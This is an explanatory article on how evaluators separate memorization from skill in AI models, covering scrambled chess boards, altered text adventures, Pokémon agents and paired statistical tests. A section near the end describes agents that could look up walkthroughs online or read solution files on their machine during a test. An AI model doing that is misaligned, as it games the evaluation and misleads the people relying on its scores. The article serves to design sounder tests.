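When only legal moves are counted, the ratio hardly changes. The rise in the other rows comes largely from a few illegal moves on familiar boards. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 made 15 illegal moves in 500 familiar positions. Each counted as 1,000 centipawns, so together they contributed 30 of the 56 centipawns in its average. Moderate reasoning eliminated all 15. On scrambled boards, it eliminated about 260 illegal moves, but 62 remained. The legal-only comparison is also flawed, because it covers only 175 scrambled boards at the minimal setting and 438 at the moderate one, and the 175 may have been easier.

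A ratio is also very sensitive when the smaller number is close to zero. A model that lost 1 centipawn on familiar boards and 40 on scrambled ones would have a ratio of 40, much worse than GPT-5's, even though it played very well on both.

The researchers also divided the relative improvement by the number of tokens GPT-5 used. Each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by 22.5% on familiar positions but only 3.8% on scrambled ones. However, GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per scrambled one. Because a loss cannot fall by more than 100%, even perfect play on the scrambled boards would have reduced it by only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. In centipawns, each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by more on scrambled boards (about 32) than on familiar ones (about 12).

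The memory explanation fits worst with the results on positions reached by random moves. None of these positions was in the database, yet reasoning cut the loss on them by 85.3%, more than on the familiar positions. GPT-5 could still have used patterns from similar positions, but it is unlikely to have memorized an answer for the exact position. Reasoning left a large gap, but the experiment does not show that reasoning works mainly by improving recall.

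### Why illegal moves are stronger evidence than weak ones

Weak play on a scrambled board may reflect the position's difficulty rather than its unfamiliarity. Kings are exposed and pieces are undefended, so one mistake can lose the game, while most sensible opening moves do little harm. Leela's average loss varied by a factor of about 14 between sets, from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns, so GPT-5's ratio of 16 with minimal reasoning looks less remarkable. But Leela is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since its training games probably included few boards like these.

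Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the scrambled boards test tactics much more than long-term strategy, and that their results on move quality cannot fully separate the effects of novelty from those of difficulty. They did not test human players, so we don't know how much people's moves would have worsened on the same boards.

Counting illegal moves avoids much of this problem because the rules are the same on every board, and legality does not depend on an engine's judgment or on how much is at stake. A person who knows the rules may need longer on a strange board but should still move the pieces correctly. The researchers cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which experts and novices looked for checks on boards that showed the pieces as either the usual symbols or letters. The letters slowed them down, but error rates stayed below 1%. That task was much simpler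 than choosing a move on a crowded board, so the experiment only partly supports this expectation.

The side to move was in check far more often on the scrambled boards. This was true of 270 of them, compared with 17 of the positions reached by random moves and two of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. Failing to account for check would therefore often cause a model to make errors on the scrambled boards but almost never on the familiar ones.

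GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves on 21.9% of the scrambled boards with a check and on only 0.9% of those without one, so nearly all its remaining illegal moves involved checks. With minimal reasoning, it also failed on 11 of the 17 checks that arose from random moves, so its trouble with checks was not limited to scrambled boards. Checks do not explain all the illegal moves, because scrambling also raised the rates on boards without a check. On those boards, GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on scrambled boards, and the other models' rates rose too.

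Claude's 72.0% illegal-move rate on scrambled boards needs a separate correction. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on these boards reached the limit. All 200 began with free-form reasoning, although the prompt had asked for a short structured answer. Answers that ended before giving a legal move counted as illegal moves, and they make up more than half of Claude's failures. Among the 300 complete answers, 54.3% were illegal. That is still far above the 2.2% on familiar boards, but the 300 are not a random sample, since Claude may have written more on the boards it found hardest.

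Some of the illegal moves may also have come from misreading the board. The researchers checked both notations for the answer but supplied the board only in FEN. A familiar row such as "rnbqkbnr" may reach the model as a few common tokens, while a scrambled row may break into unusual fragments. Pleiss and colleagues argue that a model with a robust grasp of chess should cope with this, but a model can have trouble reading the string and still know how a knight moves.

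As with retold puzzles, easy control questions would help, such as which piece is on e4 or whether White is in check. An evaluator could then present the same boards as lists of pieces and squares. The researchers propose giving models all the legal moves to choose from, which would separate knowing the rules from finding a good move. They also suggest using rare positions that can arise in real play, matched for material and number of legal moves.

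### Networks trained only on chess

Researchers who train their own small networks know which positions the networks have seen. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths) on over 500 million positions, each labeled with a chess engine's preferred move (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). They had first removed every position in which one side had two bishops on the same color of square or more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens.

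All of the network's moves were legal in ordinary test positions, as were at least 97% in the two kinds of position removed from its training data. In starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back row, 96.5% of its moves were legal. A network can therefore learn rules that carry over to new boards without writing out any reasoning, so the language models' illegal moves are not an unavoidable result of learning from examples.

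On the most extreme boards, where White had up to 15 knights, 90.2% of the network's moves were legal. These boards were easier in one way than the scrambled ones in the language-model study, because Black had only a king and so could never check White's king or pin a white piece (a pinned piece can't move because it shields its king). Pinned pieces caused all four of the network's illegal moves in a set of 1,000 unusual puzzles.

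The network's choice of moves worsened more. It matched Stockfish's first choice in 56.3% of ordinary positions, 22.7% of the Chess960 starting positions and 2.0% of the extreme ones. The decline is smaller than these figures make it look, because a starting position offers many good moves, and 88.8% of the network's choices there were among Stockfish's top ten.

In full games, the size of the decline depended on the opponent. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished third out of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. On the website Lichess, where it played people and other programs, its ratings were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and so lose strength in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games. If they are right, the language models' decline could look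 smaller when measured against people than against an engine.

In some networks, how often the moves are legal does depend on the training positions. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained two copies of a 25-million-parameter network and tested both on checkmate puzzles. The copy trained on other puzzles made legal moves 98.5% of the time, and the copy trained on engine games did so only 28.3% of the time. But the first copy learned from 13.3 million positions and the second from about 55,000, so the amount of data may explain more of the difference than the kind of position.

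Chess-GPT, a small model that Adam Karvonen trained to predict the next character in records of online chess games, also played worse from strange positions. In Karvonen's *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, the larger version of the model won 69.6% of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when the games began with 20 random moves.

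Karvonen proposed that Chess-GPT played worse because it was predicting weak players' moves, not because a memorized skill had collapsed. The model had learned to continue games rather than win them, and a game that opens with random moves was probably played by weak players. To test this explanation, Karvonen used a simple classifier to estimate the players' strength from the model's internal activity. After random openings, the classifier rated 99.4% of the players as weak.

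Karvonen then recorded the model's average internal activity in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, subtracted the weak-player average from the strong-player average, and added the difference to the model's activity during play. This "skill vector" raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% after random openings, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% in games that began from the normal starting position. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports the same 2.6-fold improvement after random openings.

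The adjustment recovered (43.2 − 16.7) ÷ (69.6 − 16.7) ≈ 50% of the lost wins. So the model still had about half of the ability it seemed to have lost, but did not use it. The other half may be missing because the model really does depend on familiar positions, or just because the adjustment was crude.

A general-purpose model asked for the strongest move should be less likely to imitate a weak player, though no one has ruled out such imitation by the models in the scrambled-board study. Imitation is a poor explanation for their illegal moves, because even weak players' recorded games consist of legal moves.

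### Tests with more reasoning

The language-model study tested GPT-5 at no higher than moderate reasoning, and Claude and Gemini at their lowest settings. Evaluators have since let models reason for much longer. The current version of Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a set of 100 new positions with a single best move each, allows up to a million tokens per puzzle. The positions come from games that began with six random moves by each side and continued with engines of varying strength, so they are new but not scrambled.

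When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five human players each tried 20 of them, and the best two solved 75%. One of those two reported taking about two minutes per puzzle. The human sample is tiny, and the puzzles the players received were slightly harder for the models than the full set. The benchmark has no matching set of famous positions, so it measures skill in new positions but cannot show how much worse a model does on them than on familiar ones.

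An outside audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude had often run out of tokens before answering. The same problem had inflated Claude's illegal-move rate in the scrambled-board study. When a model uses up its token budget, Epoch AI now asks it for an immediate move.

A more direct comparison keeps the board fixed and changes a rule. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same 200 positions under standard rules and under atomic chess rules, where every capture also destroys the pieces around it. They chose positions where the best standard move is a terrible mistake in atomic chess. Because the boards were identical, differences in material or in the FEN text cannot explain the results.

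The models gave up between 2.1 and 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under the atomic rules. More reasoning reduced this gap but did not close it. In some traces, a model correctly worked out that an explosion would ruin a move but played it anyway. Co and Konuganti saw no gap in positions they had not selected for a conflict between the rules, so the ratios apply to positions chosen as traps and are not a general rate of failure.

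They call this "policy-level memorization", meaning that the models keep to habits learned from standard chess. Yet *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, by the same two researchers, presents the same range of ratios as a failure to combine a new rule with the old ones. An evaluator could test which explanation is right by counting how many of the bad moves would be the best move under standard rules. Those moves would be intrusions from standard chess, whereas a model that lost track of the explosions should make more varied mistakes.

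## Testing agents in games that have published walkthroughs

In a chess test, a model has to find one move in each position, but winning an adventure game can take hundreds of commands. To win by recalling a published walkthrough, an agent must remember the commands in order, know which one comes next and carry out each one.

It can be hard to know which command in a walkthrough comes next, because "go north" may appear dozens of times, and each time it is right in only one situation. If a thief steals the lamp or a fight goes badly, the remaining commands won't work until the agent fixes the problem, and few walkthroughs explain how to do that. Tic-tac-toe is easier in this respect, because a model can work out a good move from the current board even if it has forgotten the earlier moves.

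An agent may play a game badly even though its training data included the walkthrough, so a low score is not evidence that the game was unfamiliar. Evaluators need to test what an agent can recall about a game separately from how far it gets when playing it.

### Three studies of Zork

Zork I is a 1980 text adventure based on a game that MIT students released in 1977. The player types commands such as "open mailbox" to explore an underground empire, and earns up to 350 points for finding treasures and putting them in a trophy case. Fans have written about the game ever since it came out.

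Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, checked what ChatGPT knew about Zork I. It could describe the setting and the search for treasure, but added that the player must defeat an evil wizard, a detail that may have come from the sequel, Zork II. When the researchers asked for a walkthrough, ChatGPT invented one in which the player opens the mailbox a second time and finds a brass lantern. In the real game, the mailbox holds a leaflet and the lantern is in the living room. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had never seen the full walkthrough or had failed to memorize it.

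Tsai and colleagues then gave ChatGPT the first 70 steps of a correct Zork walkthrough and asked where various moves would lead. It answered 62.1% of the questions correctly when the walkthrough had included the move, but only 18.5% when the move was the reverse of one in the walkthrough. For example, a player who has read that the living room is west of the kitchen should be able to guess that the kitchen is east of the living room. They concluded that ChatGPT had memorized the steps superficially and had not built a map. Some passages in Zork bend, so even a careful reader could not have been sure of every reversed move. But the gap is large, and a memorized route is little help to an agent that has strayed from it.

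In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran 34 models on 122 text games, including Zork I. They strongly suspected that the leading models had trained on transcripts of Zork, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned the game many times. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the game gives its own name in the mailbox leaflet, which begins "Welcome to Zork!" A trace that named a room or a treasure before the agent had encountered it would be stronger evidence.

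The agents had 100 steps. A player who followed the walkthrough for that many steps would earn roughly 102 points, about 29% of the full score. The best agents earned less than half of those points, so they were not successfully replaying the walkthrough, even if they remembered parts of it.

Cui and colleagues had also checked whether the models could follow a walkthrough. In a game modeled on Simon Says, the agent receives a list of up to 100 commands at the start and earns a point for each one it repeats in order. The researchers examined Zork transcripts only from models that did well on this test. These agents could carry out a long list of commands they were given, but in Zork they would have had to recall the list from training and adjust whenever the game did something unexpected.

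*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, February 2026) reported similarly low scores with newer models. Versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini played for up to 500 moves, with five runs per setting, and on average completed less than 10% of the game. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 points, fewer than the walkthrough earns in its first 100 steps. Neither detailed instructions based on the game's manual nor extended thinking helped, although five runs are too few to rule out a modest effect. The models could also see their earlier chats, so the runs may not have been independent.

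In one trace from a maze of identical-looking passages, Claude noted that the maze "has a specific solution", then considered dropping items to mark its path or trying directions systematically. It seems to have known that a solution existed but couldn't recall it. Dropping items is a standard way to tell the rooms of such a maze apart, so this looks more like pattern-based reasoning than memorization. In one run, Claude used its lantern as a marker and later entered a dark area without a light.

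Gerrits acknowledges that the models may have seen walkthroughs in training, but argues that the low scores suggest little or no contamination. That doesn't follow, because a model can be trained on a walkthrough and still be unable to use it. Only a separate test of the models' knowledge could have settled the matter.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

*FlashAdventure* (2025) tests agents on 34 short browser games, such as detective stories and room escapes, all with published human walkthroughs. People finished 97% of the games, in 26 minutes on average. No agent finished more than two games within 1,000 steps, while people held to the same limit finished about half.

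The researchers asked two models ten questions about specific situations in a sample of the games. GPT-4o showed prior knowledge or made something up on three of the questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of contamination. In one case, GPT-4o stated what a player had to do but failed to do it when it played. The paper calls this a *knowing-doing gap*, a term from an earlier game benchmark. With the same supporting software, GPT-4o reached 4.6% of the games' milestones overall and Claude reached 6.6%.

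Ten questions can reveal some contamination but cannot rule it out, because a model that could answer one in ten such questions would still have a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of missing all ten.

The researchers also gave Claude the necessary steps as hints, so it didn't have to remember them or work them out. With hints, Claude completed every milestone in a Sherlock Holmes mystery in 758 turns. Without them, it had completed only one milestone in 1,000 turns. In an escape game that depends on recognizing complex patterns, Claude didn't reach the first milestone even with hints. Memorizing the walkthrough could therefore have greatly improved Claude's result in the first game but would probably have made no difference in the second. Evaluators can provide the same kind of hints in any game to find out how much an agent could gain from perfect recall.

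Giving an agent a route can also make it play worse. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to finish games as quickly as possible. In one test, an agent wrote out every button press needed to finish a level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, and had 200 turns to improve the list. Without a starting route, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found one that took 1,918 frames (a frame is one update of the screen). When it started from a slow route of 9,498 frames, it only reduced it to 9,428.

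The chess experts had a similar problem when they found the smothered mate and overlooked a shorter win. DeepSeek abandoned the slow route when it could try up to 200 versions per turn, and then finished in 1,847 frames. The researchers had supplied the slow route in the prompt, but a memorized walkthrough might also keep an agent from looking for a better one.

### The Tea that Pokémon Blue does not contain

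In 2025, the independent developer Joel Zhang had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy role-playing game, on a livestream. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes two complete playthroughs.

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and hands it over. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants an item called Tea instead. Gemini was playing Pokémon Blue, which has no such item, but spent many hours looking for Tea to give the guard.

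This is an intrusion, like an answer to an edited riddle that fits only the original, except that the wrong answer came from a related game. Unlike the riddle answers, it could sustain itself, because the agent kept written goals and summaries of its progress and reread them on later turns. Once a false belief gets into these notes, the agent may take a very long time to get rid of it, a general problem that Google calls "context poisoning." An evaluator should therefore record when an intrusion begins and how long it lasts, rather than count every mistaken move as a separate intrusion.

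For the second playthrough, Zhang told Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard its knowledge of events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. According to Google, this seems to have worked at least partly, since Gemini avoided several errors of this kind. But it may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge in a few critical places.

The second playthrough took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first. We can't attribute the whole speedup to the new prompt, because Zhang also used a newer version of the model and had finished building the software that supported it. To isolate the prompt's effect, Zhang would have needed several runs with the prompt and several without it, with everything else unchanged.

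Gemini also solved a problem that no walkthrough covers. On the game's Cycling Road, a slope keeps pushing the player south. Zhang's software entered button presses with a delay, so Gemini got stuck in a spot that a person could have left by pressing the buttons faster. After four hours of failed attempts, it escaped by using Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited. Google argues that the training data cannot have contained this solution, because the situation never arises in the ordinary game. That is a good argument against exact memorization, but any guide to the game explains what Fly does.

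### What the helper tools contribute

The software that connects a model to a game is called a *harness*. Besides passing on button presses, Zhang's harness read information from the game's memory, turned it into text and kept a map of the places Gemini had explored. Gemini could also call on two copies of itself with special instructions, one for planning routes and one for solving puzzles that involve pushing boulders. A third copy reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns and pointed out apparent mistakes.

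Such tools make it hard to tell what the model itself remembered or worked out, partly because the developer's knowledge of the game can get into the harness. Zhang added the boulder helper after Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in one dungeon and was making slow progress on the others. A developer who knows where players get stuck can build a tool for that place, and the agent may then get through without having memorized the solution or found it unaided.

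Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) point out in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that the best-known Pokémon runs by Claude, Gemini and GPT used different games, harnesses and measures of success, so nobody could tell how much of each result was due to the model. They organized a competition in which every agent played the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader. They also ran five models with the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours and 24 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 and 21 hours. Average human players needed 1 hour and 22 minutes.

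Models without a harness made essentially no progress, even though training data contain a lot about Pokémon, including damage formulas and which attack types work best against which opponents. Karten and colleagues argue that turning such facts into thousands of good decisions is very different from the question-answering tasks on which contamination usually raises scores. Their result shows that knowledge of the game is not enough, but not how much it helps an agent that also has a good harness.

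Newer models seem to need less specialized help. Fujinuma and colleagues had each model play Pokémon Blue through the same general-purpose coding tool. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all earned the first badge, though even the fastest, Opus 5, took four times as long as the human record.

To measure how much a model relies on memory, the evaluator has to change the game while keeping the model and the harness the same. Using one harness for every model makes comparisons between them fairer, but it cannot measure their reliance on memory.

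### Altering a published game

The evaluator starts with an editable version of the game and a walkthrough known to work. Useful edits include moving an item the player needs, changing how the rooms connect, or swapping what two objects do. The evaluator also has to correct any room descriptions and hints that the edits have made false, or they will mislead every player.

Next, the evaluator checks that the altered game can still be finished. In a small game, a solver can search every possible situation. In a game the size of Zork, the evaluator may have to write a new walkthrough and run it. Games of either size are also worth checking for new dead ends, where the player can keep moving but can no longer win. Finally, the evaluator runs the old walkthrough on the altered game to find the first command that fails.

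Suppose the following six-room adventure is famous. The player starts on the Porch, with the Hall to the north. West of the Hall is the Library, which contains a brass key. East of the Hall is the Kitchen, which contains a silver key and a locked trapdoor. The trapdoor leads down to the Cellar, where a locked door to the north leads to the Vault. The brass key opens the trapdoor, and the silver key opens the Vault door. The player wins by taking the crown from the Vault.

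The published walkthrough has 11 commands: north, west, take brass key, east, east, take silver key, open trapdoor with brass key, down, open door with silver key, north, take crown. The table shows what happens to it after each of three edits.

| Edit | New arrangement | First command that fails | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11 commands |
| Move items | The two keys trade places | 3 (take brass key) | 11 commands |
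| Reconnect rooms | The Library is east of the Hall and the Kitchen is west | 3 (take brass key) | 11 commands |
| Swap functions | The silver key opens the trapdoor and the brass key opens the door | 7 (open trapdoor with brass key) | 11 commands |

The game has six rooms, each key is either taken or not, and each lock is either open or closed. If players cannot drop the keys, the solver has at most 6 × 2⁴ = 96 situations to search before the player takes the crown. The shortest solution has the same length in every version, so a longer route can't explain why an agent does worse on an altered one.

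Edits can also cancel each other out. If the evaluator moves the keys and also reconnects the rooms, the walkthrough's first six commands work again. Going west now leads to the Kitchen, but the brass key is now there too. The walkthrough fails only at the seventh command, because the player is in the Library and the trapdoor is in the Kitchen. An evaluator who assumed that two edits must break the walkthrough earlier than a single edit does would look for the failure in the wrong place.

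The next table shows what two hypothetical agents do in the version with swapped functions. Each has entered the first six commands of the walkthrough and is in the Kitchen with both keys.

| Command | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Open trapdoor with brass key (fails) | Open trapdoor with brass key (fails) |
| 8 | Open trapdoor with brass key (fails) | Open trapdoor with silver key |
| 9 | Down (fails) | Down |
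| 10 | Open trapdoor with brass key (fails) | Open door with brass key |
| 11 | Open trapdoor with silver key | North |
| 12 | Down | Take crown |
| 13 | Open door with silver key (fails) | – |
| 14 | Open door with brass key | – |
| 15 | North | – |
| 16 | Take crown | – |

Both agents win, so their success rates would be identical. The evaluator can separate them by marking command 7 as the dead step and recording how often each agent repeats it and how many commands each takes to try something not in the old walkthrough. Commands that only request information, such as "look", should not count as a change of plan. Agent A repeats the dead step twice and changes its plan on the fourth command after the failure, while Agent B never repeats it and changes its plan at once. Agent A also tries the silver key on the door, as in the walkthrough, even though what happened at the trapdoor was already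 a reason to expect that the keys had swapped roles.

If an agent tries the brass key on the trapdoor first, that doesn't show that it memorized the walkthrough, since a newcomer would do the same about half the time. But if an agent faced ten such choices in different altered games and always tried the walkthrough's option first, the probability of doing so by chance would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001.

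Repeating a failed command isn't proof of memorization. In Gerrits's study, ChatGPT kept returning to the mailbox in ordinary Zork after emptying it, which no walkthrough would recommend. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the same agent repeats failed commands in an unpublished game with a similar layout. If it repeats them just as often there, the cause is more likely to be poor use of feedback than reliance on the walkthrough.

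### Games that never had a walkthrough

An evaluator can also avoid published games. TextWorld, one of the collections in TALES, generates text adventures automatically, and Cui and colleagues used ten of its games in which the player finds ingredients and follows a recipe. Among models without a reasoning mode, the best averaged 95.5% on these games, but none averaged more than 9.5% on 54 games written by people, including Zork. For reasoning models, the best averages were 100% and 13.4%.

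The comparison mainly shows how much easier the generated games are, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of memorization. The generated games have a simpler goal and more predictable rules, and they take about 14 steps on average, compared with about 87 for the published games. If familiarity had been the only difference, the agents should have done better on the published games.

Fujinuma and colleagues tried to match the games more closely by comparing Pokémon with Tuxemon, an open-source game of the same type that appears much less often on the web. Ten models each tried to shorten a given route to the first gym. No model shortened the Pokémon route by more than 1%, while the two best shortened the Tuxemon route by 6.9% and 5.9%. But four of the ten never produced a working route in Tuxemon. The rank correlation between the models' results on the two games was −0.18, and the researchers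 concluded that success in a popular game doesn't predict success in an unfamiliar one.

The data cannot support much of a conclusion. With only ten models, a correlation of −0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.5. The models' Pokémon results were also so close that their ranking may have been largely luck. Because every model received a working route at the start, the experiment tested how well they could improve a route, not whether they remembered one.

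Two other benchmarks mainly test agents on new games. GVGAI-LLM uses small arcade-style games written in a simple description language, so researchers can quickly add games and levels. However, some of its games imitate arcade classics, so a model may recognize the type of game even when the level is new. ARC-AGI-3, from the organization behind the colored-grid puzzles, uses original games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In October 2026, Fujinuma and colleagues still described finishing such games as a challenge for frontier models.

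As with generated puzzles, the evaluator has to keep some of these games private, or developers may train agents on them. Even then, an agent may score low because it cannot read the screen, discover the rules or plan ahead, and none of these failures shows that its success in older games came from memory. An altered version of a familiar game is a better test of whether the agent relied on memory, because the agent has already shown that it can play the original.

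### Looking up the solution during a test

An agent with web access can look up a walkthrough while it plays, so it doesn't need to remember one. If the evaluator sees only the commands, copying from a website looks the same as recall, and both can look like skilled play. Gerrits does not report whether the chatbots' web search was off in the Zork study. Their low scores make it unlikely that they followed a walkthrough from the web, but if they had scored high under the same conditions, an evaluator could not have told whether they had copied the solutions, recalled them or worked them out.

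Web access causes a different problem in an altered game. A walkthrough found online will describe the original game, so an agent that reads it may try a key that no longer works. The evaluator would then record an intrusion and attribute it to training data, when the error came from the walkthrough.

The simplest way to keep an agent from looking up a walkthrough is to turn off web access. Blocking a few well-known walkthrough sites is not enough, because solutions also appear in forums, video descriptions and search engine summaries. The evaluator should also check the files on the agent's computer. Software for testing text games may come with walkthroughs so researchers can check that each game works, and an agent that can open files might read them without going online. Notes and chats from earlier runs can also reveal solutions.

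If the evaluator wants to test an agent as people use it, with search available, the test software should record every query and every page the agent opens, along with the command that follows. The evaluator can then analyze the runs with lookups separately. The queries are also evidence of what the agent remembers. An agent that searches for "Zork maze solution" before the game has displayed its title has recognized the game but probably could not recall the way through the maze.

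## Measuring the gap and ruling out other causes

A model's *familiarity gap* is the difference between its score on familiar material and its score on matched unfamiliar material. A gap can have other causes besides memorization, even when the variants are sound and the model can't look up solutions. Before treating it as evidence of memorization, the evaluator has to show that it is too large to be chance and that nothing else explains it. A hypothetical experiment with made-up numbers can show how.

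### Comparing each puzzle with its twin

If a model solves 90 of 100 famous puzzles but 60 of the 100 edited versions, which have nearly the same wording but different answers, the gap is 30 percentage points.

| | Twin solved | Twin failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Original failed | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Any model that makes occasional mistakes will solve only one puzzle in some pairs. If the edit made no difference, that one would be the original about as often as the twin. McNemar's test therefore ignores the 60 pairs with matching outcomes and checks whether the other 40 split evenly:

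(35 − 5)² ÷ (35 + 5) = 900 ÷ 40 = 22.5

By chance alone, this figure would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 22.5 about twice in a million. When few pairs have different outcomes, an exact version of the test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two language models on Yiddish text, treats each such pair as a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the invented data's 35 to 5 in 40 tosses is about 1.4 in a million.

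The test doesn't measure the size of the gap, so the evaluator should also report a confidence interval. Here the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 41 points.

Pairing controls for differences in difficulty between puzzles. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that it also makes a comparison more precise when the two sets of scores are positively correlated. In Miller's example, two models answer the same questions, their scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller gives the reduction as a third, but the example's figures work out to half. In the invented data, pairing hardly narrows the interval because success on an original barely predicts success on its twin.

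### What people's scores add

Suppose that people who have never seen the puzzles solve 50% of the originals and 80% of the twins, close to what Fascendini and colleagues found for riddles. The model loses 30 points on the twins and people gain 30, so the difference of the differences is

(90 − 60) − (50 − 80) = 30 − (−30) = 60 points

People scored higher on the twins, so the model's loss can't be explained by the twins being inherently harder. If people had instead dropped from 80% to 50%, their drop would have matched the model's, and greater difficulty could have accounted for all of it.

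These results don't show that memorization accounts for 60 points, because that assumes a model with no memory of the originals would have gained 30 points, as people did. A model that starts at 90% can gain only 10. People may also do badly on the originals for a reason that doesn't apply to models. Fascendini and colleagues suggest that people default to literal readings, which hurts them on riddles with a trick.

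### Splitting the drop

To see how much of the loss depends on the familiar wording, the evaluator retells the twins with new names and settings. The model now solves 75 of them, regaining 15 of the 30 points it lost.

Pairing matters more here because the same rise from 60 to 75 can come from different numbers of gains and losses. If the model gained 15 puzzles and lost none, the McNemar statistic is 15² ÷ 15 = 15. If it gained 40 and lost 25, the statistic is 15² ÷ 65 ≈ 3.5, too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. In the invented data, it gained 20 and lost five, so the statistic is 15² ÷ 25 = 9, and a result that large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

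The remaining 15 points are harder to interpret because the new wording may have made the puzzles more difficult. The evaluator can check this by retelling the original puzzles too. Suppose the model solves 80 of the retold originals.

| | Famous wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 90 | 80 |
| Edited puzzle | 60 | 75 |

The edit lowers the score by 30 points in the famous wording but only 5 in the new wording. The famous wording raises the score by 10 points when the famous answer is right and lowers it by 15 when that answer is wrong. A model that sometimes recites the famous answer would produce this pattern, whereas difficult vocabulary would lower both scores in the right-hand column.

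Malek and colleagues retold their trivialized puzzles but not the originals, so their data allow only the simpler split. On the 64 puzzles with all three scores, GPT-4o fell from 58% on the originals to 33% on the trivialized versions, then recovered to 52% on the retold ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 67% to 53%, then rose to 70%. It could exceed its original score because a trivialized puzzle is easier than its original. The o3 model had no drop to split, scoring 73% on the originals and 75% on the trivialized versions.

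### Why 30 puzzles asked ten times are not 300 puzzles

A model may solve a puzzle on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often ask each question several times. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model 30 original riddles ten times, which produced 300 answers per model, but a model's answers to the same riddle tend to be alike. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer all ten times and the nine extra runs add nothing.

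Miller separates the two sources of chance variation. If n puzzles each receive K answers, the standard error of the average score is

√[(V + W ÷ K) ÷ n]

where V is the variance in success rates from one puzzle to another and W is the average variance among repeated answers to the same puzzle. More runs shrink only the second part. Miller gives an example in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The table applies those values to several designs.

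| Design | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 30 puzzles, asked once | 9.1 |
| 30 puzzles, asked ten times | 5.8 |
| 30 puzzles, asked without limit | 5.3 |
| 300 puzzles, asked once | 2.9 |

Under these assumptions, asking each of 30 puzzles ten times is as informative as asking 75 puzzles once. An evaluator who counted the 300 answers as separate puzzles would report a standard error half as large as the true one.

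McNemar's test requires a single result for each version of a puzzle. With repeated runs, the evaluator can average the results for each version and analyze the difference between the two averages in each pair. The evaluator can also resample the data many times to see how much the gap varies. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, recommends resampling whole groups of related answers rather than individual answers. For twins, this means keeping all the answers to both versions together. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting just to make its answers more consistent, because this can change the score being measured.

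Puzzles can also resemble one another. Ten variants of one river-crossing puzzle measure much the same thing, so they should count as a group. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

With few puzzles, an evaluator can detect only large gaps. In 30 pairs, a 30-point gap might mean the model solves only the original in ten pairs and only the twin in one, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. A 10-point gap might mean it solves only the original in four pairs and only the twin in one, which would happen by chance about 38% of the time.

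### Mixed-effects logistic regression

When several models and people answer the same puzzles repeatedly, a single logistic regression can cover all the comparisons. It works with the odds of success, the probability of solving a puzzle divided by the probability of failing it. In the invented data, the model's odds fall from 90 ÷ 10 = 9 to 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, while people's odds rise from 1 to 4. If the model's odds had also risen fourfold, they would have reached 36, which corresponds to a score of about 97%. Adding people's 30-point gain to the model's 90% would instead give an impossible 120%.

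A simple version of the regression is

log odds = baseline + effect of the edit + effect of being a model + extra effect of the edit on models + puzzle adjustment + solver adjustment

The first four terms are *fixed effects*, which describe the comparisons of interest. The adjustments are *random effects*, which account for differences in puzzle difficulty and solver skill. The method is called "mixed" because it has both. The term for the edit's extra effect on models is the difference of differences, measured in log odds.

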